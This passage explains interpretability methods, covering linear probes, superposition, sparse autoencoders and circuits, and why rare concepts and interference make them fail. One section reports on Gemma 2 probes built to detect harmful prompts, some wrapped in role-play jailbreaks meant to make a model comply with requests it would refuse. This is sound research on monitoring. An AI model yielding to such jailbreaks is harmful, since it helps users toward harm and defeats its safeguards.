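A probe may fail on a rare concept because the network has no linear representation of it. Training reduces a network's average error, and a rare concept has little effect on that average. But a rare concept also needs little of the network's capacity, because it seldom interferes with other concepts. Small artificial networks show how these two effects trade off.

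### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress the values of m artificial concepts, which they call features, into an activation of only d numbers and then recover them. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. As in the linear representation hypothesis, the activation x is a sum of directions vᵢ weighted by the features' values. The network learns these directions and then estimates each value as

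ReLU(vᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on features of greater importance.

After training, a feature may have a direction perpendicular to all the others, a direction that overlaps with some of them, or no direction. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

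The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features in one dimension. Suppose they are present with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and have importances 1 and I, respectively.

| What the network stores | Directions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1 and 0 | I(p₂/3 − p₂²/4) |
| Feature 2 only | 0 and 1 | p₁/3 − p₁²/4 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 1 and −1 | p₁p₂(1 + I)/6 |

Storing both features causes errors only when both are present, because an absent feature gets a negative reading, which ReLU sets to zero. If feature 2 is rare, the loss from dropping it and the loss from storing both are both roughly proportional to p₂, so its frequency hardly affects which option is better. Storing both is better than dropping feature 2 whenever I exceeds about p₁/(2 − p₁). This threshold is 0.026 if feature 1 is present 5% of the time, and 0.33 if it is present half the time.

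A feature's own frequency matters more when dimensions are scarcer. Elhage and colleagues also tried five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, so each feature adds a positive error to the readings of its two neighbours, which ReLU does not remove. Keeping a rare feature therefore adds error that depends partly on how common its neighbours are, while the benefit depends on how common the feature itself is. Once one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and stored the remaining four as opposite pairs.

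Whether a network represents rare features can depend on weight decay, which normally shrinks the network's weights during training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) repeated the experiment with different weight decay settings. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came mainly from the features they left out. With negative weight decay, which makes the weights grow, they represented all the features.

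Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Their networks also receive every feature as an input and only have to copy it, whereas a network that adds numbers has to compute a carry from the digits.

### Counting facts in the training text

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* compares the representations in real language models with counts from their training data. The study covers 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a star's constellation. For the OLMo models, it searched about two trillion tokens of training text and counted every sequence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. GPT-J's training sequences could not be reconstructed, so the study counted documents instead.

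To measure linearity, they fitted one linear map per relation, from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation from which the model predicts the object. They calculated each map from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples. They then used the maps to edit activations, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked is the relation's causality score.

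This score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. A thousand occurrences in two trillion tokens is one per two billion, so a concept can make up a tiny share of the text and still have a linear representation.

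The evidence is correlational, as the study acknowledges. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, and a causal test would require retraining models with different counts. The study also tested checkpoints saved during training. Relations above the threshold had high scores even at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, so the correlation is less likely to reflect only a model's general improvement over time. But the correlation was weaker (0.42) for eight commonsense relations, where co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often the text expresses the relation.

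The thresholds are also not strict minimums. In the study's abstract, linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above them, although according to its conclusion they will not form below them. A model can also have the facts despite a low score. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five examples, although causality was only 44% and each star appeared with its constellation an average of 21 times. A linear probe might do better than the map here, because the map has to work for every constellation at once, while a probe for Orion only has to separate Orion's stars from the rest.

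### Why sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labelled positives, but their training loss still favours common concepts. Suppose a concept with base rate π adds a vector of length c to the activation whenever it is present, and no other SAE feature reconstructs any of that vector. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error is c² on a share π of the inputs. With one, the SAE can use a coefficient f, which changes the loss on those inputs to

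(c − f)² + λf,

where λ is the penalty on large coefficients. The best choice is f = c − λ/2, which lowers the average loss by π(c − λ/2)².

For the same c, representing a concept present in 1% of inputs therefore lowers the loss 10,000 times as much as representing a concept present in one input per million. Even a second feature for the common concept, which captures its finer variations, lowers the loss more than the rare concept's first feature if it removes over 0.01% of the common concept's c².

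An SAE is also trained on less text than the network it describes. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started one experiment with general-purpose SAEs trained on two billion tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about twice in that much text, but about 2,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, enough to exceed that model's threshold. The paper cites an estimate by Anthropic researchers that an SAE might need a billion features to capture such a concept reliably.

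Training is also slow for rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that if an isolated feature is active with probability ρ, the average update to its direction is proportional to ρ. The paper proposes a training method that speeds up learning by dividing out this factor, but learning a rare feature still lowers the loss very little.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with known features, a few common and many rare. Each SAE explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the concepts in them.

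Muhamed and colleagues tried to improve coverage by specialising a general SAE in one field. They used a small sample of text from that field to retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, then continued training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of sample text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. The specialised SAE had features for a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE given further training on general text did.

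They also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average of the losses Lᵢ on N inputs with

(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N].

Suppose 999 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. An ordinary average gives the last one a thousandth of the total weight in training, while the tilted loss with t = 1 gives it 89%. Tilting reduced the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error, and it can make training slower and less stable. It also gives more weight only to inputs with large errors, so it helps little with a rare concept that contributes only a short vector.

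Their best-known result concerns a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. They then removed the SAE features most responsible for this. For the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy, the classifier scored 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After retraining, the scores were 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender is not a rare concept either, so this experiment is weak evidence about coverage. Specialisation also requires a researcher to know which field to sample.

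Human labels can be used to distinguish concepts that an SAE misses from concepts that the network lacks. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on the outputs of image networks. For each of 312 labelled bird attributes, they looked for the SAE feature, or combination of up to three features, that best matched the labels. Every kind of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same labels. Much of the information was therefore linearly accessible in the network but missing from the SAE's individual features.

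Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the features matched to this concept clearly failed. None of the four images that activated them most strongly showed purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the lack of training examples, which is plausible, but this is a single case and could have other causes. Features matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so the SAE may have trouble with a color's location as well as with rare concepts. A linear probe could show whether the image network separates birds with purple underparts from the rest, though it would have very few positive examples to learn from.

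The SAE in this example had only 256 features, fewer than the number of attributes, but combinations of features can also represent concepts. Groups of up to three of these features can represent at most about 2.8 million concepts, according to a bound in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The bound limits what an SAE could represent but does not predict what it will learn in training.

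Even a suitable feature may fail to activate, because an SAE's encoder only approximates the best coefficients for each input. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates this cause from poor coverage in training, too few active features, and the form of the representation. It recommends testing each suspected cause while holding the others fixed.

### Absent or only missed?

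Four further tests can help a researcher interpret a failed linear probe.

| Test | A good result supports | A poor result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Many more positives | the first probe had too few examples | any linear separation at this layer and token is weak |
| Nonlinear probe | the activation contains enough information to work out the concept | the information is absent here, if the sample was large enough |
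| Same probe on a larger model | the labels and method work, so the smaller model may lack the representation | little, since both models may lack it or the method may be at fault |
| Behavioural test | the network distinguishes the cases somewhere | absence, unless the network represents the concept without using it |

The number of positives needed depends on how weak a representation the researcher wants to rule out. If the classes in the earlier example of a difference-of-means probe in 4,096 dimensions are only one standard deviation apart, the expected AUC is 0.51 with ten positives, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.76 with 100,000. A score near chance is therefore uninformative with ten positives, but with 100,000 it makes a separation of this size very unlikely. The information may still be at other layers or token positions, so the researcher should repeat the test there.

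A nonlinear probe can succeed by doing the computation itself. If a model stores the digits in a column separately and never adds them, a linear probe cannot detect that they sum to nine, but a small neural network used as a probe can. The nonlinear probe would do just as well when trained on the digits' input embeddings, which would show that the probe is doing the addition.

A probe's poor result is more convincing when the same method works elsewhere in the model. For example, Wen and colleagues' probes could not decode the column sum from the earlier layers of Qwen3-4B but decoded the sum's last digit well from the last layer, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the failure.

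By the OLMo thresholds, a relation with 2,000 co-occurrences should have a reliable linear map in OLMo-7B but might not in OLMo-1B. But Wu and Wei found that probes on larger models need fewer labels, so with a small sample, a probe could succeed on the larger model and fail on the smaller one even if both represented the concept. Comparing the two models is fair only once extra labels no longer improve either probe.

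A behavioural test for cascades could use pairs such as 3627 + 6375 = 10002 and 3627 + 6372 = 9999, whose operands differ only in one units digit. A model that answers many new pairs correctly must be using the units to determine the leading digits. The difference between the two answers must also be linearly readable from its last layer, because a language model computes its output scores as weighted sums of the rescaled last activation.

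A probe for "this carry passed through three columns" could still fail on that model. To write the correct digit, the model must represent whether a carry arrives, but not how far it has travelled. To test whether the model handles cascades, a researcher should therefore probe for the incoming carry and report the probe's accuracy separately for cascades and near misses.

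## What limits linear decoding when many concepts share one space?

Even after training on unlimited examples, a linear probe can misread a concept that the network represents linearly, because other concepts with overlapping directions also affect the probe's output. The size of this effect depends on how many concepts are active at once and on whether the probe must work for every combination of them or only for typical ones.

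### Signal and interference

If an activation is the sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m, as before, a probe w for concept i reads (leaving out the bias)

w · x = cᵢ(w · vᵢ) + Σ cⱼ(w · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Positive interference can lift the reading of an absent concept above the threshold and cause a false alarm, while negative interference can hide a concept that is present.

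Two concepts with overlapping directions don't have to interfere, because a probe can point in a different direction from the concept it reads. Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The probe w = v₁ picks up 0.6 of concept 2, but w = (1, −0.75) gives w · v₁ = 1 and w · v₂ = 0. Logistic regression made this kind of correction when it tilted away from an unrelated concept in Marks and Tegmark's example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) constructs a more extreme case. Its concepts all lie close to one direction and its probes all lie close to another, almost perpendicular direction, yet every reading is accurate. The construction needs long vectors and fails if all lengths must be close to 1, but it shows that the angle between two concept directions doesn't determine how much of one concept a good probe for the other will pick up.

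Tilting a probe can remove all the interference only if the concept's direction is not a weighted sum of the others. If it is, a probe perpendicular to all the other directions is also perpendicular to this one, so its output does not depend on the concept. When a d-dimensional space holds more than d concepts in general position, every concept's direction is a weighted sum of the others.

Training can't make the overlaps arbitrarily small either. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, a classical bound reviewed by Shi and colleagues implies that the average squared overlap between two of them is at least (m − d) / (d(m − 1)). With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.000243, while random directions average 0.000244. Training can therefore barely reduce the average below that of random directions, but it can change which concepts overlap, for example by concentrating the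 overlap between concepts that rarely occur together.

### Two concepts in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out how well a linear decoder can read two independent concepts stored in opposite directions in one dimension, as in the earlier toy network. The concepts c₁ and c₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the activation is x = c₁ − c₂.

The best linear estimate of c₁ is p + x/2. If p is small, this is about one half when only concept 1 is present and about minus one half when only concept 2 is present. The variance of c₁ is p(1 − p) and that of x is twice as large, so their squared correlation is exactly one half. A linear estimate can therefore explain at most half of the variance of either concept, however rare the concepts are.

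As before, a ReLU decoder is wrong only when both concepts are present, which happens with probability p². Its error as a share of the variance is p² / (p(1 − p)) = p / (1 − p), or about 1% when p = 0.01.

A linear classifier also does well here. The rule "x is above one half" detects concept 1 whenever concept 2 is absent, so at p = 0.01 it has 99% recall and no false positives. The linear probe fails only when it has to estimate the concept's value. A low R² from a regression probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing, and a researcher who only needs to know whether the concept is present should fit a classifier before concluding that it is missing.

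### Decoding all the concepts together

When few concepts are active, a nonlinear decoder can search for a small set of them that reproduces the whole activation. Suppose three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. If only concept 1 is active, with the value 1, then the activation x is v₁. But the values (1 + t, t, t) produce the same activation for any t, and t = −1 gives (0, −1, −1).

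ℓ₁ minimisation picks the values with the smallest sum of absolute values. Here the sum is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the method finds the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). Linear probes along the three directions would give 1, −½ and −½. But if all three concepts have the value 1, the activation is zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

Compressed sensing is the theory of when such a search succeeds. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough to exactly recover every input with at most k active concepts, provided the directions are suitably spread out, as random ones usually are.

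Sparse coding is a version that tolerates noise. It looks for the coefficients h₁, …, h_m that minimise

½ |x − (h₁v₁ + … + h_m v_m)|² + λ(|h₁| + … + |h_m|),

where λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, usually starts with every coefficient at zero. It compares the rebuilt activation with the real one, adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the difference, shrinks them towards zero, and repeats, typically 100 to 300 times. Once it has attributed part of an activation to one concept, it no longer counts that part as evidence for concepts with overlapping directions. A linear probe can't do this because it applies the same weights to every input.

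The disadvantage of sparse coding is that it needs a dictionary, which lists the directions of all the concepts that may be active, while a linear probe needs labels only for its own concept.

### Reading every combination

Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read all m concepts whenever at most k are active. The concepts' values lie between −1 and 1, and each reading must be within ε of the true value. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log m is enough, and a width of order (k² / log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost as fast as k², while decoding by ℓ₁ minimisation needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to k. With either decoder, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the width.

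To show that k² log m is enough, Garg and colleagues point each probe along its own concept's direction. If every pair of unit-length directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active concepts contribute less than ε in total. Two random directions overlap by more than ε/k with probability at most 2 exp(−dε² / 2k²). With fewer than m²/2 pairs, a suitable set of directions exists once d reaches 4k² ln m / ε².

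The lower bound is harder to prove because the probes may point anywhere. The argument uses a table whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap between probe i and the direction of concept j:

1. Suppose that some probe overlaps with 2k other concepts by more than ε/k each. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with just those k concepts active would produce an error above ε. Every probe must therefore have fewer than 2k such overlaps.
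2. Link two concepts if either one's probe overlaps with the other's direction by more than ε/k. On average, each concept then has fewer than 4k links. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, some group of at least m / (4k + 1) concepts has no links between its members.
3. Within this group, the table is close to 1 on the diagonal and at most ε/k in size elsewhere. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table so close to the identity matrix must have a rank of at least order (k² / log k) log(m/k).
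4. Every entry is a product of two vectors with d numbers each, so the rank of the table can't exceed d. The width must therefore be at least as large as the rank in step 3.

Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order even for concepts that are either present or absent and probes that only need a threshold to separate the two cases. Adding an increasing activation function such as ReLU doesn't help, because it never reverses the order of two scores. If the scores after the bias and activation function separate the positives from the negatives, a threshold on w · x would too. The same reasoning applies to each feature of an SAE whose encoder is one linear layer followed by ReLU.

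These bounds describe how the required width grows, but their constants matter a great deal in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million concepts with 100 active at once. It gives a width of about 920 for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and notes that a typical layer of 4,096 dimensions lies in between. Both estimates assume the unknown constants in the formulas equal one. The paper's simulations suggest a constant of about two for nonlinear recovery, which would make the width about 1,800. For linear recovery with ε = ½, the construction with random directions would need 2.2 million dimensions.

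The lower bound for value estimates doesn't cover this example. It requires ε to be above √5 k^(3/2) / √m, which is 2.2 here, but even a probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1. For a million concepts and ε = ½, the theorem applies only up to k = 36. Garg and colleagues state the classifier version for any k below √m, which would include k = 100. However, the step that uses Alon's theorem needs k²(4k + 1) to be less than m, which is true only up to k = 62.

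### Reading a typical combination

A much smaller width is enough if the probes don't have to handle the worst combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes a set of k active concepts, with values of at most 1 in size, and then draws all m directions at random. Each probe points along its own concept's direction. Without other noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

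d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ).

The width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². For a million concepts, with ε = ½ and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,100 dimensions for k = 20 and 15,300 for k = 100.

The proof relies on cancellation. The overlap between two random directions has mean zero and variance 1/d, so interference from k active concepts has variance at most k/d. Vompa shows that, for each probe, the probability of interference larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−dε² / 2k), and sums this bound over all m probes.

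This result is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because their bound must hold for the combination of active concepts that is worst for each probe. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 with the largest positive overlaps with a given probe have an average overlap of about 0.06. If only those 100 concepts were active, each with the value 1, the interference would be about 6.2. For 100 concepts chosen without regard to overlap, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.16.

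The width given by Vompa's formula again grows quadratically with k if the guarantee must cover all combinations at once. There are roughly (em/k)^k possible sets of k concepts, so the failure probability δ for each set must be smaller than one divided by that number. The logarithm in the formula then grows to about k ln(m/k), and multiplying it by k gives a width of order k² log(m/k).

Which case is more relevant depends on the inputs, because a trained network has only one set of directions. The typical-case result applies only if the choice of active concepts on an input is unrelated to how their directions overlap. In language, the two are often related. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they occur together. Their interference helps a probe on ordinary text but could mislead it on "Christmas in July". A near miss in arithmetic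 could mislead a probe in the same way, since it shares most of its digits and column sums with a real cascade. Vompa also says the connection between these guarantees and how language models work is speculative.

### False alarms from interference

Interference from many random directions is close to normally distributed. In Vompa's simulations of up to 4,096 concepts in 64 to 512 dimensions, a normal approximation came close to the measured failure rates when failures were rare. We can use this approximation to estimate how often a probe would fire when its concept is absent.

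Suppose d = 4,096, every active concept has the value 1, and the threshold is one half. With 100 active concepts, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) = 0.156, so the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The false-positive rate is then about 0.0007. The table shows how this rate and the resulting precision change with k.

| Active concepts (k) | Standard deviation of interference | False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | Precision at a base rate of 1 in a million |
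|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 97% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.0007 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.8% | 0.008% |

If a million concepts are equally common and 100 are active at a time, each has a base rate of 1 in 10,000. On a typical input, nearly all of the probes for the 100 active concepts fire, but so do about 690 others, so only 13% of the alarms are correct. Each probe has an AUC of about 0.999997, which shows that a probe can have a nearly perfect AUC even when most of its alarms are false.

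Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers recall from 99.9% to about 95%, but it raises precision to 99% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and to 54% at 1 in a million. Random interference from 100 concepts therefore doesn't prevent a linear probe from detecting a rare concept if the researcher can set the threshold accurately and the concept is always active at full strength. A weakly active concept would fall below the higher threshold.

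Nobody knows the right k for a real language model. The SAE in the spam experiments kept about 408 features active at a time, but that number depends on how its developers trained it. Real concepts also differ in strength, and a few strong ones can interfere more than many weak ones.

A probe can avoid interference that comes mostly from a few hundred common concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, making the probe perpendicular to 400 of them reduces the separation between positives and negatives, relative to the remaining interference, by only about 5%. Interference from a million equally common concepts with random directions is much harder to avoid, because it is almost equally strong in every direction.

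Interference also increases the number of positives that a probe needs. As shown earlier, a difference-of-means probe with unlimited negatives needs d/s² positives to come within 45 degrees of the true direction. If interference is the only noise, the squared separation s² equals d/k, so the probe needs k positives. With 20 other concepts active on each input, ten positives give an AUC of almost 1, even though the direction is still 55 degrees off. With 100 active concepts, ten positives give an AUC of about 0.91. These figures assume that the other active concepts vary independently from one positive to the next. If the same few accompany the rare concept every time, averaging can't remove them, and the probe learns them as part of the concept.

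### Concepts in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when a concept appears alongside different concepts after training. They created artificial activations with known directions, usually with ten concepts active at a time and each active value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The decoder had to tell whether the value of concept 1 was above one half. In the training data, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test data, it was always active and appeared only with concepts from the second half. A decoder that had learned to rely on the concepts that appeared with concept 1 in training would fail.

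They compared several decoders. The linear probe was trained with the true concept values as labels. The SAEs and DL-FISTA learned their own directions without labels. DL-FISTA does this by alternating between decoding activations with FISTA and improving its dictionary. An ideal version of FISTA used the true dictionary. A logistic classifier then predicted the label from each decoder's output.

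FISTA with the true dictionary classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained the information needed for the task. With 500 concepts or fewer, DL-FISTA reached 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but it did worse than the linear probe at larger sizes. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

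Another experiment had 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, which is close to the minimum for sparse decoding, so interference was severe. With at least 1,000 training examples, DL-FISTA reached 88% accuracy on the new combinations and the linear probe reached 68%. All the SAEs did worse than the linear probe. By the same normal approximation as before, even a probe pointing exactly along the direction of concept 1 would be right only about 80% of the time. Interference alone could explain most of the linear probe's errors, and the change of combinations probably accounts for many of the rest.

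To find out why SAEs failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its one-pass encoder with FISTA. The average correlation between decoded and true values stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, not the decoding method. With 5,000 concepts, the directions learned by both DL-FISTA and the SAEs had a cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. One kind of SAE activated the right number of features at this size, but only 3% of them were correct. With 100 concepts, the same kind had learned good directions, with an average cosine of 0.93. The appendix reports that FISTA improved on the SAE encoders fairly consistently, so the encoders also contribute something to the failure.

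The trouble with larger numbers of concepts may come from too few examples of each. With ten concepts active at a time, 5,000 training examples contain each of 500 concepts about 100 times on average, but each of 10,000 concepts only five times. In the experiment with 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's correlation with the true values rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, when each concept again occurred about 100 times. Sparse coding can remove interference that a linear probe can't, but its dictionary must be learned from examples, and a shortage of them affects rare concepts most.

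Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the methods on real activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying professions from biographies and classifying the sentiment of product reviews.

| Model | Linear probe | SAE | DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

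On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. But its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 percentage points on each model, compared with 20 points in the artificial experiment with 100 concepts. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, so these results don't show how any of the methods would handle new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. They trained the dictionaries for Pythia-70M on only 50,000 tokens, while developers train general-purpose SAEs on billions.

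Vompa's experiments on real models suggest that a more elaborate decoder doesn't always help. Replacing activations of Qwen3-4B with the output of a one-pass SAE increased its prediction loss by 0.100. An SAE that finds one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next increased the loss by only 0.041, but one that repeatedly corrects all its coefficients together increased it by 0.132 after 16 rounds. These figures measure how well the SAEs preserve the model's behaviour, so a small increase doesn't guarantee that the directions correspond to real concepts.

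### Why a linear probe for harmful intent held up

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much better result for linear probes on new data. They trained probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect user prompts with a harmful purpose. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it contained.

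The training set had 4,046 examples with four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of harmless disguise. The new data had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two different jailbreaks and two different disguises. An ordinary linear probe, which could use every dimension of the activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on the original distribution and about 0.999 on the new data.

Probes on a few SAE features did worse on new data than the linear probe. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better because they should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. A single feature could not fit even the training data well. About 20 features were enough for the original distribution, but they did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

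The SAEs failed to capture some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on an SAE's reconstruction of them. The second probe's AUC was only 0.002 lower on data from the training distribution, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The researchers suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them.

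In both studies, SAEs did no better than linear probes, so the results conflict only on how well linear probes generalize to new data. Several differences between the experiments could explain this conflict.

The artificial activations were much more crowded. Ten active concepts in 47 dimensions is the same ratio as about 870 in 4,096. If fewer concepts of comparable strength are active in Gemma, its probes face less interference.

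The training data also differed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues never paired concept 1 in training with any of the concepts that accompanied it in the test, while Smith and colleagues paired harmful intent with four kinds of jailbreak and included harmless prompts with similar wording. This variety makes a probe less likely to rely on any one accompanying concept. The test jailbreaks may also have resembled the training ones, since several of the prompts asked the model to play a role.

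Harmful intent is also a broad concept, so a linear probe can combine evidence from many directions related to danger, violence or deception without needing a separate direction for harmful intent. In the artificial task, only the value of concept 1 determined the label, and everything else was interference. A narrow condition such as a carry that passes through three columns is probably closer to the artificial task in this respect, because related concepts such as a column sum of nine also occur in the near misses.

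Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to clean their data before training the probes. One feature responded to question marks, which led them to discover that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences in formatting. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and done worse on new prompts. The probe's AUC of about 0.999 doesn't show what fraction of the prompts it flags would be harmful if harmful prompts were rare.

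## What does sparsity mean for the study of circuits?

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step of computation, such as combining two concepts into a third. Researchers who look for circuits face a shortage of examples, as do those who train probes. The shortage is often worse for circuits, because such a step can occur far less often than the concepts it takes as inputs.

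### Steps that are rarer than their inputs

Suppose a network computes "A and B", where A and B are independent and each is present in one token in a thousand. They occur together in one token in a million. A sample of ten million tokens contains about 10,000 tokens with A and 10,000 with B, but only about 10 with both. If the computation also requires a third concept that is independent and equally rare, all three occur together in one token in a billion, and the sample probably contains no examples.

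Concepts in real text are often not independent, and "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together far more often than this calculation suggests. But a conjunction can never be more common than the rarer of its inputs. Other kinds of steps don't have this problem. For example, "A or B" is true of about one token in 500.

A probe can also classify the ten positives correctly without using B. A probe that reads only A fires on all ten and on just 0.1% of the negatives, so its AUC is 0.9995. But its precision is only 0.1%, because it fires on the 9,990 tokens that have A without B. These near misses outnumber the positives by about a thousand to one, yet a random sample of negatives contains hardly any of them.

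### How averages hide a rare step

A common way to find the parts of a circuit is to remove a component of the network and measure how much the loss rises. A language model's loss at a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. An increase of 5 nats means p fell by a factor of about 148, for instance from 74% to 0.5%.

If removing a component raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect on the others, the mean loss rises by only 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats. A component whose removal adds 0.001 nats to every token has twice the average effect, although its effect on any one token is negligible. A search that discards every component with an average effect below 0.001 nats would keep the second component and drop the first.

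Noise makes the rare effect even harder to detect. Suppose the removal also randomly shifts the loss on each of the other tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The average effect then reaches twice its standard error only after about 200,000 tokens, of which about 20 involve the rare step. Measuring only those 20 tokens would show the 5-nat effect immediately.

The same dilution affects any score averaged over ordinary inputs. In Vompa's tests, the least damaging sparse autoencoder raised the loss by 0.041, so it could have erased about eighty steps of this size. A network that got wrong every carry running from the units through the next three columns would lose only 0.045 percentage points of accuracy on random sums.

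### How shared neurons compute many ANDs

If concepts A and B have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, one neuron can compute their conjunction as ReLU(A + B − 1). Giving every pair its own neuron is expensive, since 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a layer can manage with far fewer neurons if few concepts are active at once:

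1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the concepts, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active concepts in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active.
2. To read "A and B", average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both A and B.
3. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless its subset happens to include another active concept. If neither is active, it takes two others to produce any output.

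Suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads a random 5% of 1,000 concepts. About 25 neurons then read both concepts in any given pair. The table shows the average reading for a pair.

| Concepts active on the input | Both of the pair active | One active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 2.90 | 1.95 | 1.13 |

With five active concepts, a threshold of 0.675 detects all ten active pairs and produces less than one false alarm on average, using a fiftieth of the neurons that the one-per-pair method needs. With 40 active concepts, the readings vary so much that a threshold halfway between 1.95 and 2.90 produces roughly 1,600 false alarms, though only 780 pairs are active.

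Such a circuit would be hard to find by examining one neuron at a time. Each AND depends on about 25 neurons, so removing one of them changes the reading by only about 4%. Each neuron also contributes to more than a thousand ANDs.

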